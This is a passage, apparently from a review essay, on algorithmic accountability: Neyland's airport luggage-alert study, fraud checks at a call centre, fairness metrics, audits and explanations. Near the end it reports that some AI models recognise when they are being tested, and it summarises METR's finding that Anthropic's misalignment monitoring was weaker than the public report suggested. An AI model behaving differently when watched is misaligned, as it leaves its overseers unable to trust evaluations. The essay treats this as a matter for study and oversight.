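The airport project tried to open its system to questions through an ethics board. A more common proposal is transparency, which means showing outsiders what an algorithm contains or how it works. The basic argument for it is that people need this information to contest the algorithm.

Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies computing and journalism, made an early case for journalists to investigate algorithms in *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* (2013). Companies and governments were using algorithms to rank, classify and filter, usually without explaining how. Reporters could ask for disclosure, and if a company refused, they could still vary the algorithm's inputs and work out its behaviour from the results.

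Neyland cites Diakopoulos as an example of framing accountability as "openness and transparency", and refers to the "pointlessness" of achieving that kind of openness. The label does not quite fit Diakopoulos, whose second method needs no openness from the company.

### What a reader learns from the luggage rule

Neyland's main evidence is the published luggage rule. Readers cannot tell from it whether an alert will be sensible or who would have to answer to the traveller. Neyland therefore distinguishes transparency about an algorithm's content or logic from accountability, which also concerns its outcomes.

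The example shows that publishing a rule is not enough, but calling publication "pointless" is an overstatement. A traveller who knew about the 60-second threshold could object that a minute is too short for someone looking after a small child, or complain that an alert had come after only 40 seconds. Anyone planning to leave a dangerous bag could also use the published threshold to avoid an alarm, a drawback that Neyland's example does not show. This risk is a reason to show some details only to a trusted panel.

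The media scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make a related critique in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), which lists ten limits of transparency. For example, seeing a system is different from understanding it, disclosure achieves little if the people who see a problem cannot act on it, and a disclosure may describe a system that has since changed. They recommend examining the whole arrangement of people and machines, not only the code. Neyland reaches much the same position from a single case, though he does not discuss their article in the book's chapter on accountability.

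Recent work on public registers, which list the algorithms that organisations use, gives a better reason to continue with disclosure. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) checks existing registers against the requirements in a concept paper for a future German register. It marks requirements about internal matters that no outsider can inspect as "No Access" instead of dropping them. The paper argues that showing such gaps can support accountability, particularly where privacy, security or safety does not clearly justify the secrecy.

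### Judging card fraud "in the moment"

Neyland's later work with Semire Yekta concerns decisions that outsiders hardly see. In *Online fraud detection*, Yekta and Neyland (2024) studied a customer service centre that decides which online card payments are fraudulent. Such centres do some of the policing of fraud, but the rules that govern the police do not cover them.

Yekta's doctoral thesis, *The Social Construction of Online Fraud* (2019), which Neyland supervised, draws on four years at a German company with about 1,000 employees that handles enquiries for online shops. Yekta checked orders for fraud there and later needed about 11 months to get the employer's permission for the research. The 2024 article probably uses the same fieldwork.

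An automated system blocked suspicious orders. Each morning, before the phone lines opened, a few employees reviewed them and judged whether each customer was genuine or fraudulent, often without clear evidence. When a customer called about a blocked order, the agent sometimes had little evidence besides the caller's voice. Yekta also indicates that employees were not equally likely to suspect a "John Smith" and a customer with a foreign name.

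The shop usually bears the cost of a mistake. If someone pays with a stolen card, the shop loses the goods and must refund the cardholder, who may not notice the payment until a bank statement arrives. Employees therefore have to decide without proof. Yekta and Neyland found that cost and time pressures shorten procedures that might otherwise be lengthy. They conclude that the centre manages accountability "in the moment", so staff deal with responsibility for a decision inside the centre as they make it.

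This kind of accountability is hard to extend to people outside the centre. A regulator who arrived a month later might find an order marked as cancelled but no record of the doubt about a caller's voice, and the customer data is too sensitive to share freely. The centre's own records are also likely to be lopsided, because banks and cardholders will report many of the frauds it let through, but an honest customer whose order it cancelled may shop elsewhere without complaining.

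### Measuring who receives false alerts

Research on computational fairness, accountability and transparency, largely in computer science, measures, audits or explains algorithmic systems. One of its basic measures is the false positive rate. For the airport, this would be the share of travellers who triggered an alert among those who had not abandoned anything. Researchers calculate the rate separately for different groups and compare the results.

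The figures below are invented. They describe a week's travellers at an airport, none of whom abandoned a bag.

| Group | Travellers | False alerts | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a pushchair | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| With a pushchair | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| Everyone | 11,000 | 260 | 2.4% |

Travellers with pushchairs are three times as likely as other travellers to trigger a false alert. An observer in the control room could easily miss this, because 200 of the 260 false alerts concern other people. Neyland's kind of observation might show how the software mistook a pushchair for a suitcase, but it would not show how the two rates compared. If there were only 50 travellers with pushchairs, the difference could well be chance, because a 6% rate would mean three false alerts instead of the one expected at 2%.

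Researchers use several such measures, and these can conflict. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the system has a 2% false positive rate and detects 90% of abandoned bags for each of two groups of 10,000 travellers. In the first group 100 people abandon a bag, and in the second 10 do. About 31% of alerts about the first group will be correct (90 out of 288), but only about 4% of alerts about the second will be (9 out of 209).

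The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the general problem in 2017. Let *p* be the share of a group who abandon a bag, *v* the share of alerts that are correct and *m* the share of abandoned bags that the system misses. Then:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If *p* differs between two groups, an imperfect system generally cannot have the same false positive rate, the same *v* and the same *m* for both. Somebody has to decide which inequality matters most, since that can't be derived from the formula.

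Observation is a better way to question what goes into the table. To count an alert as false, somebody has to decide what "abandoned" means. If a bag's owner has spent two minutes in a coffee queue 15 metres away, the alert is correct under the rule, but an operator might well call it a false alarm. Comparing ethnic groups is also difficult, because the airport would have to record travellers' ethnicity, which would conflict with the project's aim of storing less.

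The table does not explain the difference either. The cause may be that families wait beside a play area with a shiny floor. Engineers who saw only the rates might retrain the software on pictures of pushchairs. Someone who had read Neyland on the airport's lighting and tiles would probably check the floor first. Neyland does not make this comparison with fairness measures.

### Audits and explanations

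Auditors can use such measures without seeing any code. *Data Patching* (2026) traces this "black-box" approach to civil-rights studies of housing and employment, which researchers later adapted to computers using scripts, simulated accounts and controlled data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that the auditor tries to hold everything else constant so that any remaining difference in treatment points to discrimination.

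An audit of this kind could make the fraud centre somewhat more transparent, though Yekta and Neyland's abstract does not propose one. Volunteers could place pairs of orders that matched as closely as possible except for the customer's name. The auditor would know that every order was genuine, so the audit would reveal mistaken cancellations that the centre's records tend to miss. Somebody would still have to sit with the staff to learn what they were thinking.

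Explanation methods address why a system produced a particular result. For the luggage rule, an explanation could give the smallest change that would have prevented the alarm, such as staying within 10 metres of the bag. The earlier step of labelling a shape "luggage" is harder to explain. Some methods highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the label, which might show an engineer that the software had responded to glare. Cooper, Moss and colleagues (2022) write in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that computer scientists have tended to treat transparency as a property of the model, but that newer work also covers how developers framed the problem, where the data came from and why they chose that model. The newer work is closer to Neyland's interests.

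Neyland's suspicion of formal audits predates the airport project. The book draws on Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997), which argued that audits can redirect what organisations try to achieve. It also cites Neyland's article on accountability in universities, *Achieving Transparency* (2007), to support the point that an organisation can use its openness to market itself.

Some computational researchers have similar worries. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which helps forensic scientists interpret DNA evidence. It argues that an audit should lead to consequences, or at least oblige the organisation to act on the findings. A badly designed standard can lend credibility to audits that arguably comply with it without achieving its creators' aims.

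Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, in *Accountability Capture* (2025), argue that keeping records for accountability changes the work they describe. They surveyed 100 practitioners and found tension between internal and external requirements, as well as some resistance from employees. If the fraud centre made its staff write down a reason for each cancellation, they might learn to enter "address mismatch" when the real reason was a caller's voice. The regulator would then have more records but a less accurate understanding of why staff made cancellations.

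### Changing systems and different sites

In Neyland's view, auditing the airport project would have meant treating its experiments as "frozen in time". Computational researchers recognise this problem too. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) concerns fairness audits of language models that companies buy from a provider, and treats the findings as something that can expire. One proposed remedy is for the company using the model to audit it continuously, but that company does not change the model itself or see when the provider changes it.

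Neyland's objection that systems keep changing supports dating audits and repeating them, but it is a weak reason not to do them. If a system makes thousands of decisions between updates, an auditor can measure that version and then test the next. The airport prototype changed too often for that, so an error rate from one month might have meant little in the next. The objection is therefore much stronger for unfinished systems than for those in regular use.

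Some AI models can recognise when somebody is testing them, a difficulty that the luggage software did not have. A test may then be a poor guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere, even if nobody has changed the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's Claude models, lists among its limitations that this evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

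Results from one site may also not hold at another. Cooper and colleagues discuss this as part of robustness, which includes whether a model still works on data unlike its training data. In principle, researchers could run the luggage software in five terminals and compare the error rates. Neyland's account suggests that these rates would depend on each terminal's cameras, floors and staff as well as on the software. The test would still be worth doing, because large differences between terminals would support Neyland's argument and small ones would count against it. An ethnographer's findings may also not hold at other sites, and a study of one project cannot show whether they do.

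### Who may ask questions

Cooper and colleagues use a model of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. In this model, an actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can question and judge the actor and may be able to impose sanctions. Anyone who applies the model has to say who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances.

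In the airport project, the partners were the actor and the ethics board was the forum. But Neyland mentions no sanction the board could impose, and travellers had only the board to ask questions for them. The model makes these gaps easier to see than Neyland's distributed witnessing does, though he does not use the model in the chapter on accountability. Cooper and colleagues agree with Neyland that transparency is not sufficient, but they consider it necessary, partly because a forum needs it to identify who is responsible.

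Anthropic argued in its August 2026 report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used the internal version of the report, which contained more information than the public one. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

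The finding about monitoring supports Neyland's preference for informed questioning over disclosure alone, although Neyland does not make this comparison. Someone who read only the public report would probably have thought better of the monitoring than METR did. But the public cannot check METR's judgement against the missing examples, and the reviewers relied entirely on what Anthropic had written. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

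Closer access did not give the public more to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was a "high-access" study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR disclosed the redactions, as it was free to do.

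An outside review can still change what the public reads. In May, METR (2026) found that one section of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it expected the company to update the public version. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends agreements that specify what auditors may examine and how they may use it, with independent mediators to settle disputes over access.
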